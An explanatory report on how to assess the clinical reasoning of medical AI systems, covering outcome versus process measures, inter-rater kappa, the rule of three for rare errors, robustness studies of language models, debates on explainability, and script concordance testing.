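# Assessing how medical AI reasons, not only what it diagnoses

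## What does it mean to assess clinical reasoning?

Clinical reasoning is the thinking a doctor, nurse or other health professional uses to get from a patient's complaint to a view of what is wrong and a plan for dealing with it. Medical schools teach it, and examiners have spent decades developing ways to test it separately from whether a student's diagnosis is right. They do this because a student who reaches the right diagnosis through poor reasoning will eventually misdiagnose another patient by reasoning the same way. The same concern applies to AI systems that advise clinicians, and researchers have begun to test those systems with the tests educators designed for people.

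### One patient, four doctors

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman becomes suddenly breathless, with sharp chest pain, four days after knee surgery. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to her lungs and blocked an artery there.

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* covers patients like her. Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System* summarises the diagnostic pathway. Doctors first estimate how likely a clot is, taking into account risk factors such as recent surgery. If they put the probability below 50%, they order a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment released when the body breaks down a clot. If the D-dimer is high, or the initial estimate was above 50%, they order imaging, usually a CT scan of the lung arteries.

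Suppose three doctors see the patient and all diagnose pulmonary embolism. The first notes the sudden onset and the recent knee operation, then considers pneumonia, a heart attack and a collapsed lung. She finds no fever and nothing on the heart tracing or chest X-ray to support them, so she judges a clot more likely than not and orders a scan. The second cannot choose between embolism and pneumonia and guesses. The third follows a rule of thumb, "surgery means clot", and considers no other cause once he hears about the operation.

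An examiner who marks only the diagnosis gives all three doctors full marks, but their different reasoning will affect how they diagnose the next patient. Suppose he has pneumonia, with a fever and a productive cough four days after a hip operation. The careful doctor will probably diagnose him correctly, the guesser has an even chance, and the doctor with the rule will diagnose a clot.

Good reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. A fourth doctor might weigh the woman's findings just as carefully and order the same scan, but the images are slightly blurred and the radiologist reports no clot. The scan also shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung. The doctor diagnoses pneumonia, writes that embolism remains possible, and plans an ultrasound of the leg veins if the woman does not improve. The diagnosis is wrong, but it is hard to name a step the doctor should have taken differently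 with the information available.

Educators therefore distinguish an outcome measure, which scores the final answer, from a process measure, which scores how someone reached it. The two can give different results. For *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012), four experienced internists reviewed the records of 247 breathless patients in five Dutch hospitals, looking for faults in the reasoning and, separately, for diagnoses that were wrong, late or missed. They found at least one fault in 163 cases (66%) but a diagnostic error in only 34 (13.8%), so at least 129 cases had faulty reasoning without a diagnostic error. In 10 cases (4%), an error or harm occurred although the reviewers found no fault.

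Process still mattered in that study, since cases that ended in error or harm contained more faults. The 66% needs some care, though, because the team deliberately set a low threshold for what counted as a fault, and the reviewers read each record months after discharge, when they could often see the outcome. One of the faults would fit the case of the woman with the knee operation. A doctor had not ordered a D-dimer although the patient's risk score indicated one, and later explained, "I already had a diagnosis for the patient."

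### What clinical reasoning consists of

Medical education has no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, even among specialists. For *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020) had six pairs of reviewers decide which papers helped to define the term. Each pair read seven papers, and agreement within the pairs ranged from 14% to 71%. The team stopped work, and each member wrote down their own definition of clinical reasoning. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2018) describe how these definitions differed in *Drawing boundaries* and urge researchers to state the definition they are using. When the review resumed, the team found that only 37% of its 625 papers used the words "clinical reasoning", and that the papers contained 110 other terms for it. A newer review of 26 studies by Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues, *Epistemological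 Issues in Clinical Reasoning*, also found no consensus; six of the studies gave no explicit definition.

Definitions matter because two tests with the same label can measure different things. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, give the example of "judgment". Some surgical researchers have used it to mean respect for tissue and measured it by how much force the surgeon applies. Elsewhere in medicine it means sound decision-making.

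This report's working definition of clinical reasoning is gathering and weighing information about a patient to form, revise and justify a view of the problem and a plan. It follows Gruppen's (2016) broad description in *Clinical Reasoning*, in which the physician forms a picture of the problem, uses it to decide what to find out next, revises it, and repeats the process until confident enough to act. The definition has six parts, which the woman's case can illustrate.

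Gathering data means taking the history, examining the patient and ordering tests. What the doctor looks for depends on what she already suspects. For example, she checks the calves for swelling because she has thought of a clot. She then condenses the findings into a problem representation, a one- or two-sentence summary of the features that matter for diagnosis. Here it might be "58-year-old woman, four days after knee surgery, with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain". The patient's hay fever belongs only in the full notes. If the doctor omits the surgery from the summary, she makes the diagnosis much harder to reach.

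The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, here embolism, pneumonia, heart attack and collapsed lung. Weighing evidence means judging how much each finding raises or lowers the likelihood of each condition. Sudden onset makes pneumonia less likely but does little to distinguish an embolism from a collapsed lung, so the doctor needs the X-ray to do that. The "surgery means clot" rule fails at this step because it gives all the weight to one finding. Justification is the doctor's explanation of why embolism ranks above the other conditions.

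Management, the last part, is deciding what to do. Doctors treat an embolism with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, but this patient has a four-day-old wound that could bleed, so her doctor must decide whether to give the first dose now or after the scan. Cook, Durning and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of management reasoning*, treat such decisions as a distinct subset of clinical reasoning. Researchers have studied them less than diagnosis. Gruppen's explanation is that a diagnosis can be marked right or wrong, whereas several different plans may be defensible and it is often clear only in hindsight which was best.

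### How educators test it

Each of the main methods covers only some of these parts. Most start from a real patient, an actor or a vignette (a short written case).

- In a multiple-choice question, the student reads a vignette and picks the best answer from a list.
- In a script concordance test, the student judges how a new finding changes the likelihood of a hypothesis, and examiners score the answer against those of an expert panel.
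- In a patient management problem, the student chooses which information to collect and what to do as a structured case develops.
- In a simulation, the student questions and examines a trained actor and then gives a diagnosis.
- In direct observation, a supervisor watches the student at work and rates the performance against set criteria.
- With written notes, an examiner scores the student's write-up of a patient, often using a rubric (a scoring guide with described levels).
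- In chart-stimulated recall, an examiner goes through a clinician's own notes and asks for the thinking behind particular entries.
- In a think-aloud protocol, the clinician voices thoughts while working through a problem, and researchers analyse the recording.
- With a concept map, the student draws how findings, mechanisms and diseases connect.

A multiple-choice question about the woman would mostly test whether the student can name the embolism, so the guesser could pass it. A think-aloud recording would probably reveal both the guess and the rule of thumb, but it takes an expert's time to analyse and covers few patients. *Evaluating the Clinical Reasoning of Student Health Professionals* (Brentnall, Thackray and Judd, 2022) reviewed 61 papers on tools for clinical placements and simulation. About half concerned two instruments, the script concordance test and a rubric for nursing students'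 judgement, and the tools overall assessed diagnosis more than management.

### What changes when the reasoner is a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by repeating that prediction one piece at a time. Given the woman's vignette, it can write a diagnosis, a ranked differential and a treatment plan. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Developers first obtained these traces by asking for them in the instructions. Later, beginning with OpenAI's o1 series, they trained models to produce long ones by default. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses of these models in hospitals: summarizing patient records, automating documentation,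 conversing with patients and early forms of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. When a model is used for decision support, its faulty reasoning can affect a patient's care if the doctor finds it persuasive.

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the logic that leads to it), and finds that most evaluations assess only the conclusion. For practical testing, it helps to split reasoning behaviour in two, so that there are three things an evaluator could assess.

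The answer is the easiest to assess, because an evaluator only has to check whether the model wrote "pulmonary embolism". The expressed reasoning is whatever the model writes in support, such as a paragraph citing the sudden onset, the type of pain and the operation. The underlying process is the computation that produced the answer. A model whose answer depends entirely on the word "surgery" could still write the paragraph a careful doctor would write, since its training text contains many like it, so an evaluator who reads only the paragraph cannot tell what the answer depended on.

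*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores only expressed reasoning for this reason. Under the rubric, a score is a judgement about one response to one case and prompt, not direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients. Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers have to intervene to learn about the process, for instance by altering a piece of clinical evidence and observing whether the output changes. Such tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

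A doctor's notes can also differ from the reasoning behind them, sometimes making it look worse than it was. When Zwaan and colleagues interviewed the Dutch doctors about apparent faults, some said they had done the check but not written it down. One usually looked at the pressure in the neck veins but did not always record a normal result. A language model's fluent trace may well have the opposite effect, making its process look better than it is.

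### Reliability, kappa and validity

Whatever is being assessed, a score is useful only if it is reasonably stable and supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

Scores are reliable if a different rater, day or set of cases would give much the same result. The choice of cases is a particular problem in medicine. According to Gruppen, the most reproducible result in the field is that performance depends heavily on the content of the case, so success with one clinical problem predicts little about success with another. A test of clinical reasoning therefore needs many patients.

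Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for measuring consistency between raters, such as two physicians who each label the same 100 AI-written explanations "sound" or "flawed". It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: flawed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

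They agree on 80 of the 100, an observed agreement of 0.80. But both use the label "sound" 80% of the time, so even if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the cases. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

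A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.38 is much less impressive than "80% agreement" sounds. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both raters had called half the explanations sound, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether two raters who both write "flawed" have the same flaw in mind. Zwaan and colleagues had two reviewers independently read each of 25 records. They could calculate kappa for whether a fault had occurred, but not for what the fault was, because the number of possible faults was unlimited.

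In current educational thinking, validity is the strength of the evidence for a particular interpretation of test scores and the decision that follows, and reliability is one part of that evidence. Gordon and colleagues object to calling a test "valid" or "not valid" as though this were a fixed property. They describe a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that divides the argument for validity into four steps. For an AI system, a rater might first turn the model's explanation of the woman's case into a number. The evaluator then takes that number, with others, as a sign of how the model handles similar written cases, and next as a sign of how it would do with real patients on a ward. Finally, a hospital uses the result to decide whether its doctors may consult the model. Each step needs its own evidence, and a high kappa supports mainly the first.

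The evidence for an assessment also applies only to the kind of people it was collected from. Gordon and colleagues point out that an exam good enough to pass medical students in paediatrics is not necessarily good enough to license paediatric residents. A language model differs from a medical student much more than a resident does. A student who writes a clear justification for suspecting an embolism has usually had to understand the case. Examiners rely on that link when they mark the note, but someone has to test whether it holds for a language model.

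## Why not judge medical AI by its diagnoses alone?

A hospital choosing an AI system could count how often its diagnoses are right. Patients care more about that than about how the system reached them, and a diagnosis is easier to grade than an explanation. The argument for also assessing the system's reasoning has four premises: a right answer can rest on a cue that fails in other patients; test cases differ from real ones; serious errors are too rare to count quickly; and a clinician who has to act on advice needs to know the reasons for it. Each premise has weak points, and the history of medicine partly supports the argument's opponents.

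### Right answers from the wrong cue

If a phrase in exam questions usually goes with a particular answer, as "surgery" might with "clot," a language model can score well by learning to match the two. Researchers look for such shortcuts by changing a question so that the shortcut stops working but the medical content stays the same.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The team took 100 questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question the replaced answer was "Reassurance", so a model had to see that every remaining option was wrong. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. In March and April 2025 they gave both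 the original and altered versions to six models, with instructions to reason step by step.

Every model did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers out of 68 to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each got 18 to 25 fewer right. One of those three also started with 63 but fell to 40, so the ordinary exam scores alone would have made it look as good as DeepSeek-R1.

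Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. On an ordinary exam question, a candidate only has to find the best option and can do so while unsure that it is right. To choose "None of the other answers", the candidate has to reject every other option outright, which is harder. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study didn't test any, so it can't show how many. The drops therefore reflect both reliance on familiar answers and the extra difficulty of the new task. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why two models that tied on the original questions ended up 17 apart.

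*Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which Nature Medicine published in June 2026, tests whether AI models use shortcuts to answer questions that come with a medical image. The researchers asked the questions again without the images, and leading models often still picked the right option. The models also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. A right answer without the image is evidence of a shortcut only if the question cannot be solved from the text, and a good doctor can sometimes solve these questions from the text alone.

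*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a July 2026 paper in Nature Health, describes a more aggressive test. An AI agent takes a case that a model has handled correctly and rewrites it to make the model fail. It might add a distracting story, a detail meant to trigger a known thinking error, or a physiologically impossible value. The researchers tried this on MedQA questions and then on 192 open-ended health cases, for which physicians had written scoring criteria such as "refer to emergency department". All the models proved fragile. Even before any rewriting, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored only 42% on the open-ended cases. But because the agent searches for changes that make a model fail, it will find more failures than ordinary patients would cause. The study is therefore better evidence that these models can fail than of how often they would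 fail on a ward.

Newer models have replaced o3 and all six models that Bedi and colleagues tested, so the 2025 figures should not be quoted as the error rates of a system on sale today. The two that the team classed as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest questions. Most later models work in the same way, so current ones may lose fewer still. But the general problem has not obviously gone away. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built a new benchmark with six frontier models from the OpenAI, Gemini, Claude and other families. In November 2026 they still described models as strong on board-exam questions and weaker in complex medical reasoning. The finding that carries over best from the older study is that two models with the same exam score behaved very differently once the questions changed. An evaluator cannot rule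 that out for a new model without checking.

### Exam patients and real patients

The writer of a vignette already knows the diagnosis, and does part of the model's reasoning for it by including the findings that point to that diagnosis and leaving out most of what doesn't matter. A real patient who is breathless may forget to mention an operation, and her record may list a drug she stopped taking last year.

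Several groups report a gap between exams and practice. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) opens by saying that near-perfect scores on licensing exams don't adequately reflect how complex and diverse real practice is. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites a large study in which models showed limited performance when making recommendations for real emergency-room visits. Rao and colleagues' 2026 study of separate reasoning tasks, announced in Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, also suggests such a gap.

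Taken alone, this is a reason to test systems on more realistic cases, and someone who cares only about outcomes can accept it without examining a model's reasoning. MedHELM largely takes this approach, widening the range of tasks to five categories, including writing clinical notes and communicating with patients.

No test set covers every kind of patient, so an evaluator has to predict how a system will do with patients unlike those in the test. This gap is a reason to assess a model's reasoning only when combined with the fact that models can reach correct diagnoses through shortcuts. To predict how a model will do with other patients, it helps to know which findings its answers depend on. If a model's diagnosis of embolism changes when the evaluator deletes the knee operation from the vignette, but not when she deletes the sudden onset and the chest pain, the model will probably do badly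 with clots in people who have had no operation. The evaluator can predict this even if the test includes no such patients.

Altered cases can also be unrealistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, warns that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, for example when their cases don't match routine clinical data in structure or completeness. A vignette with an impossible blood pressure may be a fair test, since people do mistype readings, but one with three unrelated anecdotes probably isn't.

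### Three thousand cases without a miss

The arithmetic of rare events gives the most precise of the four premises. A hospital wants to know how often an AI system misses a condition that could kill the patient. It runs the system on n cases, experts establish the right answer in each, and they find no serious miss. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of getting through all n cases without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

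(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 cases without a serious miss, a hospital can be 95% confident only that the AI's rate of serious misses is below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n cases without a miss is about 3/n. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious miss, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 4,700 cases for a bound of 1 in 1,000.

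Experts have to adjudicate every case, meaning that they review it and decide what the right answer was. The Dutch study of breathless patients covered 247 records, and 3,000 is twelve times as many. The total also overstates how thoroughly the system has been tested for serious misses, because only patients with a dangerous condition can suffer one. If 1% of the 3,000 patients have such a condition, the system has faced only 30 of them. Even if it missed none of those 30, its true miss rate among patients with dangerous conditions could still be almost 10%.

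Comparing two systems takes far more patients than evaluating one. If a new system halves the rate of serious misses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a trial needs about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Evaluators can write rare emergencies into a test instead of waiting for them to occur. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* did this with the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes across 21 clinical areas, and the researchers varied each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some of those patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. The study found this serious problem by measuring outcomes on a few dozen cases,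 without analyzing the tool's reasoning.

The premise holds mainly for systems that are already fairly good. If a system misses one emergency in 200, the evaluator needs about 600 emergencies to establish even that rate, and the result applies only to the kinds of emergency in the test. A hospital can spread the work of adjudication over many evaluations by rerunning the same adjudicated cases on each new model, as long as developers haven't trained on them.

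Process measures could save time because faults are more common than errors, as they were in the Dutch study. If a model makes some faulty step in one case out of 20, an evaluator who reads 60 cases has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the number of faults indicates how safe a model is only if the faults lead to errors. The Dutch study found such a link for doctors. Researchers would have to establish it separately for a language model, which would require some of the outcome data that the process measure was meant to make unnecessary.

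### What the clinician needs to know

Suppose an AI system tells a doctor to start an anticoagulant at once for a woman recovering from surgery. If the system is right about such patients 95% of the time, the doctor has a good reason to follow it. But she also knows that the wound was oozing this morning, and she can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the system took that into account. If the system lists its reasons, she can see whether it left out the wound or has the wrong date for the operation.

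Even an accurate prediction may not settle what a doctor should do. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result is necessary for acting but not sufficient, even though most of their paper defends the use of opaque systems.

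In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) criticize Durán and Jongsma's position. They discuss the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma agree that how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions is an open question. They don't expect physicians to be programmers too, but say physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and understand the input data and its quality. It is hard to see how a doctor could do that with a language model that gave only a diagnosis.

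The grounds she needs are mostly facts about the patient and medical reasons that she can check, whether or not they produced the answer. If the system cites a high D-dimer, she can look for the result in the record. Examiners can also score such written grounds, as Brodeur and colleagues (2026) did for a model's case write-ups. The fourth premise therefore does not require anyone to understand the computation. It does assume that clinicians who read the grounds will catch more bad advice, which is an empirical question that a separate body of research addresses.

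### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics want doctors to understand how medical AI works, a standard medicine does not apply to its own treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs help patients was enough to justify prescribing them. London adds that a clinician's judgement is often just as opaque. Doctors adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses based on associations they may be unable to put into words, and the reasons they give later may be rationalisations.

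London also points out that plausible reasoning has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the trial stopped early. A committee that picked the AI system with the more convincing explanations over the more accurate one could make the same kind of mistake, and patients would have diagnoses missed as a result. London would instead have regulators limit each system to tasks for which testing has established its accuracy, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. London would also want prospective trials against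 standard care before deployment.

Durán and Jongsma reach a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism, from the theory of knowledge. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't see how that process works. Evidence of reliability comes from checks against known solutions and experimental data, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They are also sceptical of what an explanation can add. If a second program describes how an opaque algorithm classifies skin lesions in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor needs a reason to believe that description. If the reason has to come from a third program, she needs a reason to believe that one too. A language model's reasoning trace raises the same worry, because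 the doctor needs a reason to believe it describes how the model reached its answer.

In a 2021 Viewpoint in The Lancet Digital Health, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make this case on practical grounds. They call explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients, because the methods then available were unlikely to build trust, show how a decision was made or reduce bias as their supporters expected. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Later work on saliency maps supports their view. These are heat maps of the parts of a scan that seem to have influenced a model. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, says the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

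Some defenders of explanation reply that it can be useful without being complete. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes an argument comparing explanation methods to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand real gases despite leaving out a great deal about them. The comparison is limited because physicists have measured where the law becomes inaccurate, while a doctor reading an explanation of one patient's result has no such guide.

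These arguments are strong against a rule that every medical AI must explain itself, but much weaker against process measures in general. An evaluator can change a finding in a case and see whether the diagnosis changes, without reading any explanation. Durán and Jongsma count robustness analysis as evidence of reliability, and London wants developers to explore the conditions under which a system's accuracy breaks down. They would presumably welcome a better version of the "None of the other answers" test. It matters little whether that test is called a process measure or a demanding outcome measure.

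London's proposal also fits some systems better than others. Researchers can validate a program for a single task, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A general language model will answer questions about chest pain, rashes, drug interactions and much else, and no trial will cover them all. Evidence about how it handles findings in general might help researchers judge it on tasks they haven't tested. But it might not, since a model's reasoning may carry over from one clinical problem to another no better than a doctor's does.

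### If a large trial already exists

Suppose a trial randomises 100,000 patients, and those whose doctors used an AI system have fewer serious missed diagnoses and fewer deaths, even though the system's written reasoning is poor. The poor reasoning should count for very little in deciding whether to keep using that version in hospitals like those in the trial. Someone who withdrew the system because its explanations were bad would be trusting theory over results, as the mastectomy surgeons did.

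Process evidence becomes more useful when the system or the patients change. A drug stays the same from year to year, but a company may replace its AI model before trial results for the old one are available. An evaluator can test whether the new version responds to altered findings as the trial version did. If it doesn't, the trial result is a weaker guide to how the new version will perform. Checking the new version's diagnoses on stored cases serves the same purpose and would often be the better first step, but evaluators can't learn from them how the model will treat kinds of patients the cases don't include.

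Accurate predictions can mislead when they are put to a new use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the remedy is to validate a system for the exact decision it will inform. London is right, but more testing on records from the same hospitals would have kept confirming the pattern, because asthma patients there did die less often. Finding the problem required either noticing what the network had learned about asthma or running a trial in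 which patients with asthma went home.

How a system works up a patient also has consequences apart from the diagnosis. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) call for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. They are writing about agents, which carry out a series of steps in a clinical workflow instead of answering one question. An agent that ordered a CT scan for every breathless patient would find nearly all the blood clots in the lungs, but it would expose many people to radiation unnecessarily. A trial that compared only diagnoses would rate it highly. Counting scans, costs and complications as well would reveal the problem, but only after real patients had been scanned. An evaluator reading the agent's orders on 20 test cases could see the problem beforehand.

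## What do script concordance tests show about AI?

An evaluator can study how a model weighs evidence, without reading its explanations, by adding one finding to a case and asking how much it matters. Medical educators have set questions like this since 2000, when Bernard Charlin described the script concordance test. The name comes from a theory that clinicians organise their knowledge of illnesses into networks, called scripts, and recall the relevant ones when they meet a patient. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes an ear, nose and throat specialist who has been thinking about the causes of vertigo. When the next patient arrives with a lump in the neck, the specialist starts thinking instead about questions, examinations and treatments for neck lumps. Each new fact can then make the specialist think a hypothesis more or less likely, and the test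 samples these small judgements.

### How an item works

Each case opens with a vignette that leaves doubt about what is wrong or what to do. The examinee then reads a hypothesis and a new finding, and rates how the finding changes the hypothesis's likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Some items name an investigation or a treatment instead of a diagnosis, and the examinee rates how useful it now seems. The test covers only one part of clinical reasoning, the weighing of evidence, which Fournier and colleagues call data interpretation. The examinee does not have to gather information, produce a diagnosis or justify an answer.

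Experienced doctors may disagree about such cases, so no textbook supplies the key. Instead, a panel of clinicians takes the test, each working alone, and examiners give some credit for every answer that anyone on the panel chose:

credit for an answer = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose the woman with the knee operation has just arrived, and the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism. In this version of her case, the new finding is a patchy shadow on her chest X-ray that suggests pneumonia. Fifteen panellists vote on how this finding affects the hypothesis.

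| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel votes | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Eight panellists think the X-ray makes a clot less likely, because pneumonia would explain both the pain and the breathlessness, and two think it makes a clot much less likely. Four think it changes nothing, because a clot can also leave a shadow where part of the lung has lost its blood supply. One thinks this shadow is slightly more typical of a clot.

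On this item, an examinee who answers −2 moves in the same direction as most of the panel but earns only 0.25, while one who answers 0 earns 0.5. Overstating a correct shift therefore loses more credit than missing it. When a panel is nearly unanimous, however, a cautious answer can earn very little. In an example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 of 18 panellists choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, so an answer of −1 earns 0.13.

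A typical expert doesn't score 100% either. If the examiners scored each of the 15 panellists against the other 14, the panel would average 0.65 on the X-ray item. A score of 65% on a script concordance test therefore can't be read like 65% on a multiple-choice exam, where it would mean that 35% of the answers were wrong.

### What the test measures in people

According to Fournier and colleagues, a test of 20 cases and 60 questions takes about an hour and reaches a Cronbach's alpha above 0.75. Alpha rises towards 1 as the questions rank examinees more consistently. They recommend at least 15 panellists for exams with serious consequences. Panels of fewer than ten produce more error, and having more than 20 adds little. They also cite studies in family medicine, midwifery, surgery and radiology as evidence that the scores reflect clinical reasoning.

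Other results are less favourable. Groves, Dick and colleagues (2013), in *Analysing clinical reasoning characteristics using a combined methods approach*, gave Australian general practitioners and medical students two sets of about 50 questions. Alpha was 0.36 for one set and 0.60 for the other. The doctors did no better than the students, and the third-year students had the highest average on both sets. Only 12 doctors took part, and the students were volunteers who may have been more able than their classmates, so the study is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. It does show that a test of about 50 questions can be unreliable.

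A French medical school followed students through three yearly exams that combined script concordance items with conventional clinical cases. In *Script concordance test acceptability and utility for assessing medical students' clinical reasoning*, Kün-Darbois, Annweiler and colleagues (2022) report that median scores rose from 53 to 65 to 71.5 out of 100 on the conventional cases, but only from 54 to 58 to 60 on the script concordance items. The ability to weigh uncertain evidence may develop more slowly than knowledge does. But each exam contained only four or five script concordance cases, far fewer than the guidelines advise, and about four in five students who answered a survey said they had trouble understanding the questions. Many of those who added comments complained that the experts disagreed too much.

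A rating also doesn't show why the examinee chose it. The measurement researcher Clarence Kreiter objected that nobody had firmly shown a link between examinees' answers and the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) looked for that link by having 209 Australian medical students write down their thinking for each item, a written form of the think-aloud method. The students' reasoning matched the experts' for 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit and was faulty for 99.0% of the answers that earned none.

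Those rates look a little too good. One author judged all the explanations, and the team had already removed or rewritten items on which the panel split. Wan and colleagues count only three answers in which sound reasoning earned nothing because no expert had chosen that rating. Yet they also describe an item about endoscopy for stomach pain on which "a significant number of students" understandably misread the case and got no credit. They also cite Power and colleagues' earlier study of trainee paediatricians, which found both right answers with wrong reasoning and poorer answers with sound reasoning. The link between rating and reasoning is probably real for students on simple, well-edited items. We can't assume it carries over to a language model, which may choose −1 for reasons no student would have.

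### The dispute over the scoring

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013), Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage argued that the test was not ready for high-stakes exams. They objected to the credit for minority answers because it can reward judgements that contradict each other. On the X-ray item, an examinee who thinks the shadow makes a clot more likely earns 0.125, although 10 of the 15 panellists think it makes one less likely. The formula gives this credit whether the panellist who voted +1 noticed something the others missed or misread the question.

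They were also concerned about how much the key depends on who is on the panel. Alpha shows whether the questions rank examinees consistently under one key, but not whether another 15 doctors would have produced the same key. If two of the eight who voted −1 had voted 0 instead, both answers would have had six votes and full credit, doubling the score for an answer of 0.

Their last objection is to the scale itself. Panels often favour the middle ratings, so examinees can raise their scores by avoiding −2 and +2, whatever they think of the evidence. Two students may both believe that the X-ray counts moderately against a clot but choose different ratings, and the one who chooses "much less likely" loses three-quarters of the credit.

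Fournier and colleagues make a fair case for keeping some disagreement, saying that items that divide a panel somewhat are better at separating novices from experienced clinicians than items on which everyone agrees. They accept that very wide disagreement is only noise, and Wan and colleagues removed items where the votes split into two camps or spread evenly. Wan and colleagues also argue that unstable panels are mainly a problem with complex and controversial cases, and that using simpler cases avoids it. These steps help with the scoring key, but an examiner who edits every ambiguous vignette can still reward people who have learned to stay near the middle of the scale.

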